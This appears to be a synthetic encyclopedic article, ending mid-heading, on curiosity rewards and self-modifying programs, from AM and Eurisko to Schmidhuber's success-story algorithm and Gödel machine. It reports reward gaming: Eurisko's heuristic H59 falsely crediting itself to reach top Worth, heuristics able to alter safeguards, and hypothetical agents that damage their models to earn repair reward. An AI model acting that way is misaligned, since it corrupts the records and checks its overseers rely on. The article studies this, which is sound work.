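# Intrinsic motivation and novelty-seeking as learning drives for self-modifying systems

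## What novelty rewards and self-modification are

In machine learning, a novelty reward is a score a learning system gets for encountering something new or surprising, or for learning from it, whether or not this helps with any task. Self-modification is a change a system makes to its own code, weights, learning procedure or reward. Weights are the adjustable numbers that hold what a neural network has learned. Both ideas are decades old, and researchers have mostly studied them separately. The two ideas combine in systems that can find novelty in their own memory, code or weights and can also rewrite them.

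### Rewards from outside and from inside

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a line of text, chooses an action, and then receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Many agents also have a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action.

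In the textbook picture, the reward comes from a "critic" in the agent's environment. Singh, Barto and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, split the environment into external and internal parts and put the critic in the internal part, to match animals, whose reward signals arise in their own brains. An internal critic can score things that no outside observer sees, such as how wrong the agent's last prediction was.

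Extrinsic reward is reward for achieving a goal set from outside the system, such as winning at backgammon or reaching the exit of a maze. Intrinsic reward is reward that the system computes from its own learning or experience, independent of any outside goal. Many agents receive both. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total in the usual way:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

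The number β sets how much curiosity counts. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) also requires the intrinsic part to depend only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, not on hidden facts about the environment. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) excludes the internal rewards some programs give themselves for reaching a subgoal on the way to an outside goal, because the outside goal alone justifies them. It counts human curiosity as intrinsic, even if evolution produced it for survival, because curiosity now operates whether or not it helps anyone survive.

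Designers usually add intrinsic reward because extrinsic reward can be too rare to learn from. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, describes a humanoid robot that has to move a ball beyond its reach. Its hand can push a joystick that steers a toy crane, and the crane can push the ball. Nearly every random sequence of motor commands earns no reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to improve on. The experimenters instead let the robot set its own goals and favour those on which it was making progress. It practised moving its hand, found the joystick by chance, then the crane, and was moving the ball within hours. However, Schmidhuber concedes that one can always design an environment in which curiosity makes an agent do worse.

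### Four ways to measure the new

Researchers use "novelty", "surprise" and "curiosity" loosely, and the formulas behind the words reward different things. Four of them recur.

Novelty is how different something is from what the system has met or produced before. The simplest version counts visits. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, use

novelty = −log₂ (visits to this state ÷ visits to all states)

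so that a state which makes up half of all visits scores 1 bit and one that makes up a quarter scores 2. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, give another common form, one divided by the square root of the count. Neither formula contains a prediction, so neither depends on whether the agent understands what it is looking at.

Surprise is how badly the system predicted what it then observed:

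surprise = −log₂ (probability that the world model gave to what happened)

An event that the model held certain scores 0 bits, and a fair coin flip scores 1.

Information gain is how far an observation moves the system's beliefs about how the world works:

information gain = KL (beliefs after ‖ beliefs before)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the observation leaves the beliefs unchanged.

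Learning progress is how much the system's predictions improve as it learns:

learning progress = bits the old model needs to encode the data so far − bits the new model needs

Schmidhuber insists that the old and new models be tested on the same data, since otherwise an agent could appear to improve just by moving on to something easier. Compression progress, a closely related measure, is the number of bits saved when the system finds a shorter description of the same data. A model that predicts well needs few bits because only its errors have to be recorded. A strict count also includes the length of the model itself.

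### Three screens

Suppose an agent watches three screens for 100 steps each. The first is blank. The second shows a 0 or a 1 by the flip of a fair coin. The third alternates, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The agent already expects the blank screen to stay blank. On the other two it starts by giving 0 and 1 equal odds, and it works out the alternating pattern after ten symbols. If the agent counts visits separately for each screen, the totals in bits are these:

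| Screen | Novelty | Surprise | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | about 96 | 100 | 0 |
| Alternating 0 and 1 | about 96 | 10 | 10 |

A surprise reward gives the agent 1 bit per step for watching the coin, forever. For the alternating screen, it gives 1 bit per step until the agent learns the pattern, then nothing. A learning-progress reward gives nothing for the coin, because watching it never improves the agent's predictions. For the alternating screen, it gives 10 bits when the agent discovers the pattern, because the ten symbols seen so far took 10 bits to encode under the old model and take none under the new one. (Compression progress would be slightly lower, since the rule also takes some bits to write down.) Visit counts do not distinguish the coin from the pattern, even long after the agent has learned the pattern, because each symbol appears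 about half the time on both screens.

If an agent could choose its screen, a surprise reward would therefore keep it watching the coin, which is a simple case of the noisy-TV problem. A learning-progress reward would lead it to watch the alternating screen for a while and then leave. Schmidhuber makes the same point with a dark room, which is fully predictable, and a screen of white noise, which is fully unpredictable. Both are boring because neither leaves anything to learn.

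Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, put the relation between these measures into a theorem. For a learner that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability,

expected surprise = information gain + irreducible randomness

On the coin screen, the first term is zero and the second is 1 bit at every step. In a world without randomness, the second term is zero and surprise is a good reward. The theorem also covers a case the table leaves out, in which the agent does not know at the outset whether it faces a coin or a pattern. That agent would learn from the coin screen that it faces a coin. If it began by considering the two equally likely, learning which one it faced would be worth an average of 1 bit in total.

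Elmoznino and colleagues treat information gain as the ideal reward for exploration. It is hard to compute because the agent must track its beliefs about every way the world might work, so learning progress is a more practical substitute. The size of the reward depends on how the agent measures that progress. Elmoznino and colleagues' formula compares the old and new models only on the latest observation, so discovering the alternation would give a reward of 1 bit instead of 10.

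The term "information gain" can mislead because, as Belikov points out, some authors also use it for what the agent learns about the present state of the world, rather than about how the world works. In that sense, a throw of a fair die always yields about 2.6 bits, and the coin screen again gives a reward of 1 bit per step.

Whether something counts as noise also depends on the learner. Schmidhuber's example is the decimal expansion of π. A predictor that looks for statistical patterns in the previous few digits will do no better than guessing, yet a very short program can generate every digit. A screen displaying π would therefore be noise to an agent limited to such statistics, but an agent that could find the program could learn to predict it.

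Kim and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the three screens. Their agent sat in a simulated room and shifted its gaze among an object that never moved, one that went back and forth, one that moved at random, and an "animate" one with complicated but partly predictable behaviour, such as chasing or peekaboo. The intrinsic reward was learning progress, measured as the difference in error between the current world model and a slowly updated average of its past versions. They tested eight behaviours for the animate object, and for seven of them the agent's world model learned faster with this reward than with any of the rival rewards.

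### What the novelty can be novelty of

All of these formulas take a stream of data as given. In most research the data are sensor readings, such as pixels, positions and sounds, but the mathematics doesn't require this. Schmidhuber lists other things a curious system might predict, including its own actions. A system that predicts its own actions has a reason to invent new movements, even without sensory feedback.

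A system can also earn reward from its own calculations, without new input from the world. If it predicts their results, it can be rewarded for finding, say, a number sequence that obeys a law it did not know. Schmidhuber compares this to mathematical discovery.

A reward can also measure novelty in a network's hidden activations, the numbers it passes between its layers, or in its weights. One agent built by Mantiuk and colleagues counted visits to the internal codes that its world model had learned to assign to images, so what it treated as new could shift as the model learned. Those codes still describe the outside world, but weights are further removed from it. Kim and colleagues note that, when beliefs about the weights take a simple mathematical form, the distance the weights move in an update estimates information gain. An agent rewarded for that distance is, in effect, looking for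 experiences that change its weights.

Finally, whole variants of a system can be novel. A search program keeps an archive of earlier solutions or agents and scores each new candidate by how much it differs from them. Schmidhuber mentions that compression can measure this difference, because two similar behaviours compress better together than apart. This kind of novelty is a property of the population, so no single agent needs to have been surprised.

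### What a system can change in itself

Systems also differ in how much of themselves they can alter. By far the most common kind changes only its weights, under a fixed learning rule. Hou and colleagues built an agent with a policy, a world model, and a third network that estimates how large the world model's error was before its latest update. The intrinsic reward is that estimate minus the current error. At regular intervals, the program retrains the world model and the error estimator on stored experience. It updates the networks' weights but never changes the retraining procedure or the reward formula.

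A learning rule can itself be changed. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, trace this idea to a 1987 design by Schmidhuber, in which an evolutionary search could improve the learning procedures as well as the solutions they produced. In 1991 Bengio and colleagues showed that the rule for adjusting a neural network's connections could be learned. Schmidhuber's 1993 networks went further by taking errors or rewards as inputs and learning to alter their own weights, so they also learned how to learn. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly allows for language-model agents in which part of the update function belongs to the system it updates.

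A third target is the code around a model. Ren and colleagues describe a modern agent as the weights of a large pretrained model plus a "scaffold" of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An agent can write itself a new tool or reorganise its memory without changing the weights, and such edits are usually faster than retraining and easier to undo. Some systems, such as the one in *SIA* (2026), update both the scaffold and the weights. *SIA* contrasts this with an earlier system, Hyperagents, that edits only the scaffold.

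The last target of self-modification is the reward. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) gives a formal model in which one part of each action affects the world and the other selects the agent's next policy. In a second version of the model, the other part selects the agent's next utility function, which plays the role of the reward. The two versions have mostly similar consequences, but certain pitfalls appear only when the utility function can change.

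Researchers do not agree on how to rank these targets by depth. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) ranks them by how far a change reaches into the implementation, with tools and memory shallowest, control code deeper and weights deepest. The order reverses if they are ranked by how far a change departs from ordinary learning. Ren and colleagues observe that updating weights is standard reinforcement learning within a fixed problem, whereas editing the scaffold changes which actions and observations exist, and classical theory has no counterpart for that.

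It is also debatable whether a weight update under a fixed rule counts as self-modification. Ren and colleagues do not consider Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program self-improving, because its learning algorithm stayed fixed. Yet their definition includes a language model that a standard algorithm retrains on data the model generated, which seems inconsistent. Counting such updates as self-modification at least has the advantage of including ordinary curious agents as the simplest case.

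Most curiosity research considers only agents whose learning rule, code and reward stay fixed. Such an agent has essentially one way to earn more intrinsic reward, which is to observe something else. An agent that can edit itself can also scramble its weights if its reward is the distance they move. If its reward is learning progress, it could damage its own world model and collect the reward for repairing it. In a test on the agent's whole history, the damage would count as a loss and cancel that reward, but most practical systems test only on recent data, and Schmidhuber notes that a decline on older material can then go unnoticed. Self-editing can also be productive, since a system that can write new programs for itself has a supply of things to learn about that no fixed environment provides. Results about curious agents with a fixed learning rule therefore do not automatically apply to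 curious agents that modify themselves, and neither do results about self-modifying systems that pursue only an outside goal.

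## Early designs for programs that improve themselves, 1965–2003

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the likely result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". As Ren and colleagues point out, Good did not provide an algorithm. He left open how a machine would distinguish a better design from a worse one, and what would make it search for a better design in the first place.

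### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's program AM, the Automated Mathematician, appeared in 1976 and searched for interesting mathematics. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* describes how AM started with elementary concepts from set theory, such as union, and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some heuristics proposed new concepts and others judged how interesting the results were. AM kept an agenda of small tasks it could do next, in order of priority, with reasons for each. If prime numbers had proved useful, for instance, a heuristic might add the task of generalising them. In one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems, including arithmetic and the unique factorisation of whole numbers into primes.

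*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) reconstructs how AM got from sets to numbers. Lenat had supplied a test for whether two lists are equal, and AM loosened it into a test for whether two lists have the same length. AM then used a heuristic called CANONIZE to look for a standard form that any two lists of the same length would share. It found one by replacing every element with the symbol T, so that any list of five things became five Ts. Lenat named these lists "Numbers". Another heuristic was to define a new concept whenever some but not all examples of one thing were also examples of another. Some factorisations of numbers are pairs, and this led AM to the primes. It then restricted addition to primes, found that the results covered the even numbers, and proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

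Lenat reported that the person monitoring AM rarely gave it any input. But Haase argues that naming "Numbers" mattered a great deal, because AM had produced only rows of Ts, and Lenat connected them with quantity.

AM eventually stopped finding much of interest. Lenat at first thought it needed new heuristics for the fields it had opened up, and had no way to find them. To fix this, he wrote a second program, Eurisko, which stored each heuristic in the same format as any other concept, so that heuristics could examine, rewrite or generalise other heuristics. Lenat gives an example in *EURISKO*. One heuristic was to generalise anything that had often worked. Eurisko applied it to a heuristic called H12, whose condition was several tests joined by AND, and replaced the AND with OR. The new version passed its preliminary check far more often but was useful no more often, so Eurisko deleted it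 and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One that survived was never to replace AND with OR in the condition of a heuristic.

Eurisko gave every item it stored a score, called Worth, from 0 to 1000. The score rose with the number of fruitful modifications and interesting analogies an item had led to, and fell with the computer time it had wasted. When Eurisko was designing fleets for a war game, for example, the Worth of a weapon called the energy gun fell from 500 to 400 after attempts to find analogies with other weapons failed. A separate score for the gun's value in battle fell from 500 to 100 once simulated ships carried enough armour to stop it. Worth somewhat resembles a learning-progress reward, since an item's score fell when work on it stopped yielding results, but Lenat had decided by hand what counted as a result. Eurisko also had to compare each new concept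 with those already stored, because many of its "new" concepts were old ones in another form.

The war game was Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game's rules. Eurisko altered fleet designs, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Its first fleet had twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun, which was close to what most human entrants brought and what the game designers' mathematical model recommended. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle against twenty large ships, Eurisko had 46 ships left after four exchanges of fire, and the enemy had one.

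This fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the features that Eurisko had exploited, and a very different Eurisko fleet won in 1982. Many of the program's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which did not affect the ship's fighting ability.

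The program spent 1,300 hours of computer time on the game. About every 12 hours, Lenat reviewed the results, deleting heuristics that looked wrong and rewarding those that looked good. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. There was no comparison run without his intervention, so this split is only an impression.

Eurisko's results in other fields were mixed. In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to mathematics. Eurisko did better at circuit design, which took about ten times as much computing as the war game. One of its designs was a compact three-dimensional device that computes two logical functions at once.

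Eurisko could also edit its own code. It had descriptions of two equality tests, EQ (fast and strict) and EQUAL (slower and more permissive). After conjecturing that EQ was a special case of EQUAL, it went through parts of its own program substituting one for the other. This occasionally helped, but replacing EQUAL with EQ mostly caused bugs, and the reverse change was mostly useless. Lenat had also stored the program's main control loop as editable concepts so that Eurisko could improve it too, but every attempt caused bugs.

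H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, quickly reached a Worth of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of highly rated conjectures, though it had contributed nothing to them. Heuristics had full access to the code and could change any safeguard written there, so Lenat finally put a small part of the program on a protected level that the rest could not modify. Another heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that Eurisko had written, but the problem ended when that heuristic was among the first deleted.

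By then Lenat had a new explanation for why AM had stalled. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, emphasizes representation, the form in which a program writes down its concepts, and Lenat's paper on Eurisko gives the details. AM defined each concept by a piece of code in the programming language Lisp, and made new concepts by editing that code. Elementary mathematical ideas are very short in Lisp, so a small edit often produces another meaningful idea. For example, changing one word turns the definition of a set of sets into the definition of a list of lists. But as AM built on its own results, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and edits to these longer definitions seldom produced anything useful.

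Many of Lenat's heuristics had conditions or actions more than a page long, so the first attempts to make heuristics rewrite each other gave terrible results. Results improved after Lenat divided each heuristic into dozens of small labelled parts, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. The notation still had to grow by about one new kind of part for every seven heuristics that his program Eurisko found. On this account, self-improvement depended less on clever rules for making changes than on a notation in which small changes tended to make sense, and people had designed much of that notation.

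Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs, gives a different but compatible explanation, that AM stalled because some of its heuristics produced concepts they could not take as input. For example, CANONIZE recognised only a few simple operations on lists, so after producing numbers it had nothing further to work on, and AM used it only once. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained in a Usenet post that nobody had done the follow-up experiments to find out why AM succeeded and failed. He called AM a success for AI but a methodological failure. The original code was lost for many years, but copies of both programs have since turned up, according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives*.

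Interestingness, as defined by rules Lenat wrote, drove both programs. In circuit design, for instance, a device was interesting if it was nonlinear, had some form of memory, or did a known job in less space or with less power. In the war game, a fleet also had to win simulated battles, a test independent of those rules.

### Improving the procedure that improves programs

In his 1987 thesis, Jürgen Schmidhuber criticised Eurisko for depending on its user. As Ren and colleagues summarise the criticism, a person interpreted the program's output and removed its unproductive heuristics, so the program had no reliable way of its own to decide which changes deserved credit. Schmidhuber proposed assigning credit according to performance on a task instead.

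In *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, Schmidhuber (1994) traces the idea to a 1986 project in which he and two colleagues used a genetic algorithm to write small programs. A genetic algorithm keeps a pool of candidates, makes new ones by randomly changing existing ones (mutation) and recombining them (crossover), and favours those that do best. The programs improved, but the rules for mutation and crossover were crude and stayed the same. Schmidhuber wanted the system to learn better rules.

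The solution, "meta-evolution", adds a second pool of programs above the first. Programs in the lower pool try to solve the task. Those in the upper pool modify lower programs and earn reward according to how well the lower programs perform. An upper program might, for example, learn to leave working subroutines unchanged. The rules for modifying the upper pool are themselves crude, so a third pool can evolve better ones, and so on without limit.

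Each extra level requires more testing, because the only way to judge a program that modifies others is to test what it produces. Lenat had run into the same problem with Eurisko, where testing a heuristic could mean creating and testing a dozen ordinary concepts. If each level needs a dozen tests of the level below, judging one program three levels above the task takes 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 tests.

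Schmidhuber also came to find the separate levels unnatural. In the thesis, he therefore explored languages in which a program could modify itself, so that one level could replace them all. But he had no convincing way to assign credit in such a system. When a program changes how it makes changes, and reward rises much later, it is unclear which change was responsible. A program at any level earned reward only through performance on the task, and none for being new or interesting, so the drive was entirely external.

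### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber developed the success-story algorithm between 1994 and 1997 to address the credit problem. The 1994 version, called "incremental self-improvement", ran on a simple simulated computer. Each cell of its program memory held a probability for each possible instruction. The system drew an instruction according to these probabilities, executed it, and moved on. At the start, every instruction was equally likely, so the system behaved almost entirely at random.

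The system had ordinary instructions for arithmetic, jumps and actions in the outside world, plus two that raised or lowered the probability of any instruction in any cell. These two could also change their own probabilities, so one change could make later changes more or less likely. The system therefore needed no separate learning algorithm. It learned, and learned how to learn, by executing these instructions at useful moments.

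Before each change, the system saved the old probabilities on a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to come off, together with the time and the total reward so far. Several changes in a row could count as a single modification, which ended when the system executed a special instruction. From then on, the algorithm could undo it. Suppose that R(t) is the total reward up to time t, and that the modifications still on the stack began at times t₁, t₂, …, tₖ, from oldest to newest. The algorithm requires that

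R(t) ÷ t < [R(t) − R(t₁)] ÷ (t − t₁) < … < [R(t) − R(tₖ)] ÷ (t − tₖ)

The rate of reward since each modification must be higher than the rate since the one before it, and the rate since the oldest modification must be higher than the rate over the system's whole lifetime. If the newest modification fails this test, the algorithm restores the old probabilities and tests the modification before it.

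For example, suppose a system makes change A at time 100, when its total reward is 10, and change B at time 150, when its total is 20. The algorithm checks them at time 200, when the total is 24.

| Measured from | Reward since then | Time since then | Reward per unit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 24 | 200 | 0.12 |
| Change A | 14 | 100 | 0.14 |
| Change B | 4 | 50 | 0.08 |

The algorithm undoes B because reward has come in more slowly since B than since A (0.08 against 0.14). It keeps A for now because the rate since A is higher than the lifetime rate (0.14 against 0.12). But it never accepts a modification permanently. If no more reward arrived, the rate since A and the lifetime rate would both fall to 0.10 at time 240, and the algorithm would then undo A as well.

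The measured time includes the time the system spends on learning and on the tests themselves, so a modification has to bring enough reward to make up for that time too. A modification that brings no reward directly can still be kept if it leads to later ones that do, which is how the method encourages learning to learn. The system also decides when to end a modification and test it. It can wait for a delayed reward, but waiting lowers the rate of reward.

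The test cannot establish that a change caused the reward that followed it. Schmidhuber concedes that a useless or even harmful change can survive because later, better ones make up for it. Such a change benefits from other changes' success somewhat as H59 did, but through timing rather than by altering the records. It also could not alter the stack, because the part of the program that made the comparisons was fixed. The algorithm can restore old probabilities but cannot reverse what the system has done to the world in the meantime.

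Schmidhuber tested the method on two toy problems. In one, the system had 30 variables, numbered 0 to 29, and had to store each variable's number in that variable. After each round of 1,000 steps, it received one point for each correct variable, and the variables were reset to zero. Over a billion steps, about half a day of computing at the time, a version that could not modify itself averaged 1.4 points out of 30. The self-modifying version first scored 30 after 286,918 rounds. By the end it was averaging 23.7 and still improving.

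The system changed its probabilities 36,729 times in the first million steps and 9,045 times in the second million. By then only 49 entries remained on the stack, because the algorithm had undone almost all the changes. At the end of the run the stack held 185 entries from 132 modifications. Some modifications that survived during the run had changed the probability of making further changes or of ending a modification, so the system adjusted how it learned as well as what it did.

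The other problem was a small maze, in which the system earned reward each time it reached the goal and then went back to the start. It could sense whether the neighbouring squares were blocked but not where it was. After a billion steps, the version without self-modification averaged 12,637 steps per trip, and the self-modifying version averaged 79.7. Progress came in bursts. After 2.75 million steps, the fastest trip had taken 83 steps, and that record stood for the next 5.28 million. It then fell six times within about 2.5 million steps, to 32, and was 22 at the end. With unreliable sensors, the system made almost no improvement for an even longer period, then improved in a similar burst.

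In these experiments, a system that started out acting at random became much better at its task. The results do not show that the method beats ordinary learning, because the system was compared only with a version that could not learn. Schmidhuber wrote that the experiments were "not designed to impress but to illustrate", and expected that a conventional algorithm with suitable built-in knowledge would often solve such toy problems faster. He expected self-modification to be useful only when a system ran for a long time and its tasks had regularities that the designer had not foreseen. He later reported that learners of this kind had solved a more complex task in an environment much larger than most in the literature.

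External reward drove learning in all of these experiments, but in 1997 Schmidhuber also used the algorithm in a system that rewarded its own discoveries.

### The Gödel machine

The success-story algorithm evaluates a change after making it, whereas the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber introduced in *Gödel Machines* (2003), makes a change only after proving that it is worthwhile. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

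The machine starts with two programs running side by side. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the computer's hardware, the machine's own initial code, the resources that computation uses, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life. Programs that print their own code show that a machine can contain a complete description of itself.

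The proof searcher writes a candidate replacement program and tries to prove a statement of this form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

utility of switching to the new program at time t > utility of keeping the current program at time t

Every instruction for extending a proof either adds an axiom, applies a rule of logic, records an observed fact about the machine's memory, or deletes an earlier line, so a proof cannot contain an invalid step. If the searcher proves such a statement before time t, the machine immediately transfers control to the new program. That program can rewrite any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It can even rewrite the utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the old function.

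The proof only has to show which program would earn more reward, not how much either would earn. Suppose a rewrite would double the speed of one part of the proof searcher. If installing it takes a negligible part of the machine's life, it may be easy to prove the switch worthwhile without calculating any expected reward.

The paper's main result is its global optimality theorem. If the utility function can be written formally and the axioms are consistent, then whenever the machine switches to a new program, switching then has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find a different one later. The short proof relies on the fact that keeping the current program includes letting it continue to search, so the utility of keeping it already counts every better replacement the search might find. If waiting for one of those had higher utility, the target theorem would be false, and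 a sound system could not prove it. The same reasoning covers later rewrites, because the new program's utility includes the effects of every change it later makes, so the machine needs no separate levels for improving its improver.

"Globally optimal" means only that switching to the new program is better than continuing with the machine's current proof searcher. The new program need not be the best possible one, or even a good one. A machine with a poor searcher could make a mediocre change and still satisfy the theorem, because it was unlikely to find a better one.

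The theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but they must also be true for a rewrite to be beneficial in practice. Consistent axioms can still describe the environment wrongly, in which case the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite was useful. Schmidhuber suggests dealing with uncertainty by including the axioms of probability and proving statements about expected reward. The environment can then be partly unknown, but the designer still has to specify a set of possibilities that includes the real one.

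No practical version of the machine followed, and one reason is how long it takes to find proofs. The initial searcher tries programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are K possible instructions, a program of n instructions gets about 1/Kⁿ of the total time. With 50 possible instructions, a program only 20 instructions long gets about one part in 10³⁴. A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 300 million years to run each step of that program. Schmidhuber calls the method optimal in the sense that this slowdown stays constant as proofs get harder. He argues that the machine could later rewrite its searcher to reduce the slowdown, but it has to find the first useful proof with the original searcher.

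It is also hard to prove anything useful about a realistic learning system. Whether a new learning rule will help a robot depends on the robot's surroundings, the data it will collect, and everything it will later do to itself. Even with unlimited computing power, some true statements have no proof, and the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber is not worried by this because, where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". That reply is weak, since people constantly adopt programs that did well in tests, without proof that they are better. The success-story algorithm does the same. Ren and colleagues add that early self-improving systems could not scale up because they had to search enormous spaces of low-level code or network weights. Recent systems named after the Gödel machine use tests instead of proofs.

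The machine's drive comes from its utility function, which the designer supplies and which typically does not reward learning itself. Schmidhuber describes how the machine might still become curious, by proving that running experiments would increase its expected reward and rewriting its behaviour to run them. But if it would earn the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, it may instead delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for improvements.

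## From rewarding prediction error to rewarding learning, 1990–2007

In 1990, long before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber proposed a more direct way to create curiosity by rewarding a learning system for encountering things it could not predict. The first formula had a flaw, and much of the work up to 2007 aimed to fix it.

The vocabulary came from psychology. In the 1950s, many psychologists explained behaviour by drives such as hunger, which push an animal to correct a bodily deficit, and some proposed a drive to explore. Robert White objected in 1959 that exploration does not restore the body to any normal state. Daniel Berlyne instead tied exploration to perceived properties such as "novelty", "surprisingness", "incongruity" and "complexity". He called these collative variables because they depend on collating, or comparing, pieces of information, such as a sight and an expectation. Oudeyer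 and Kaplan build on this in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, where they define an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on such comparisons, whatever the information means. By this definition, a child who does homework in the hope of a good job is not intrinsically motivated, even though the motive is internal.

Berlyne also observed that people find an intermediate level of novelty the most rewarding. Schmidhuber acknowledges Berlyne as a forerunner but points out that these ideas were too informal to build an artificial agent from.

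### Reward for errors, 1990

Schmidhuber's 1990 system has two recurrent neural networks, whose activity feeds back into them so that they can remember earlier inputs. One network, the controller, chooses actions. The other, a world model, predicts the controller's next inputs, including the "pain" and "pleasure" inputs that carry the reward. To train the controller, the program uses the model to work out how a small change to each of the controller's weights would change the predicted pain, then adjusts the weights to reduce it.

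This arrangement can get stuck, as Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, explains. The controller may settle on an action that an imperfect model rates as best, and the model then never observes what the other actions would do. One remedy is to add some randomness to the actions and let the controller learn how much. Another, which Schmidhuber considered more sophisticated, is to give the controller extra reward for "a mismatch between the expectations of the model network and reality". In its simplest form,

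curiosity reward = (what the sensors report − what the model predicted)²

added up over all the sensors. In the full design the model also learns to predict its own error, and the controller looks for actions that make this predicted error large. Training should then reduce the error, so the reward fades and the controller moves on to something else, which Schmidhuber called boredom. *Deep Learning* (2020), a retrospective, classes the design as adversarial, and the controller does indeed gain from the same error that training removes from the model. The experiments in the original paper, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, did not test curiosity.

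### Reward for improvement, 1991

The 1990 formula is based on the assumption that a model with large errors will improve. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, Schmidhuber (2005) calls this assumption optimistic, because errors can also come from unpredictable noise (the noisy-TV problem) or from the model's own limits.

Suppose an agent can look at either of two lamps. A fair coin flip decides whether the random lamp is on (1) or off (0), and the steady lamp is always on. Its model starts by predicting 0.5 for both. No other prediction does better on average for the random lamp, so assume the model keeps predicting 0.5 there. Assume also that each look at the steady lamp halves the distance between the model's prediction and 1.

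| Look | Random lamp: error | Random lamp: improvement | Steady lamp: error | Steady lamp: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Total after 100 looks | 25 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

After 100 looks, an agent rewarded for prediction error has received 75 times as much total reward from the random lamp as from the steady one, and it will keep receiving reward from the random lamp indefinitely. If the agent is instead rewarded for improving its predictions, it receives reward only from the steady lamp.

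*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) rewarded improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. Improvement is hard to measure. The obvious method, comparing the model's error on an observation before and after learning from it, can show progress when the model has become worse. Suppose the model learned from the random lamp as fast as from the steady one. Seeing the random lamp on would move its prediction from 0.5 to 0.75, and its error on that observation would fall from 0.25 to 0.063. But its average error would rise from 0.25 to 0.31, because the lamp is equally likely to be on or off.

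Schmidhuber's solution was a second network that learns slowly. This "confidence network" receives the same input as the world model and learns to predict how large the world model's error will be. The curiosity reward is the drop in that estimate:

curiosity reward = estimated error before the latest update − estimated error after it

The estimate settles near 0.25 at the random lamp. If chance makes the actual errors vary, they push the estimate up about as much as down, so the rewards and penalties cancel over time. The estimate at the steady lamp keeps falling as long as the model is learning. But the confidence network's own early mistakes also affect the reward, because a network that starts with too high an estimate will lower it even if the world model learns nothing.

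The paper also describes an alternative in which the second network predicts how much the world model's output is about to change. If the model moves a tenth of the way towards each observation, its prediction for the random lamp rises from 0.5 to 0.55 when the lamp is on and falls to 0.45 when it is off. The average change is zero, so the second network learns to predict no change and the agent earns no reward. At the steady lamp, the changes all go in the same direction, and the agent earns a reward equal to their expected size. This version rewards steady change in either direction, so an agent could also earn reward while its model steadily got worse.

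Schmidhuber tested the version with the confidence network in a two-dimensional world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. The agent chose its actions with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward for each action in each state. The agent could therefore cross familiar states without reward to reach one where it expected to learn. The world model's error, measured only on the predictable reactions, fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the curious agent concentrated on the states where its model could still improve.

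### Reward for a change in beliefs, 1995

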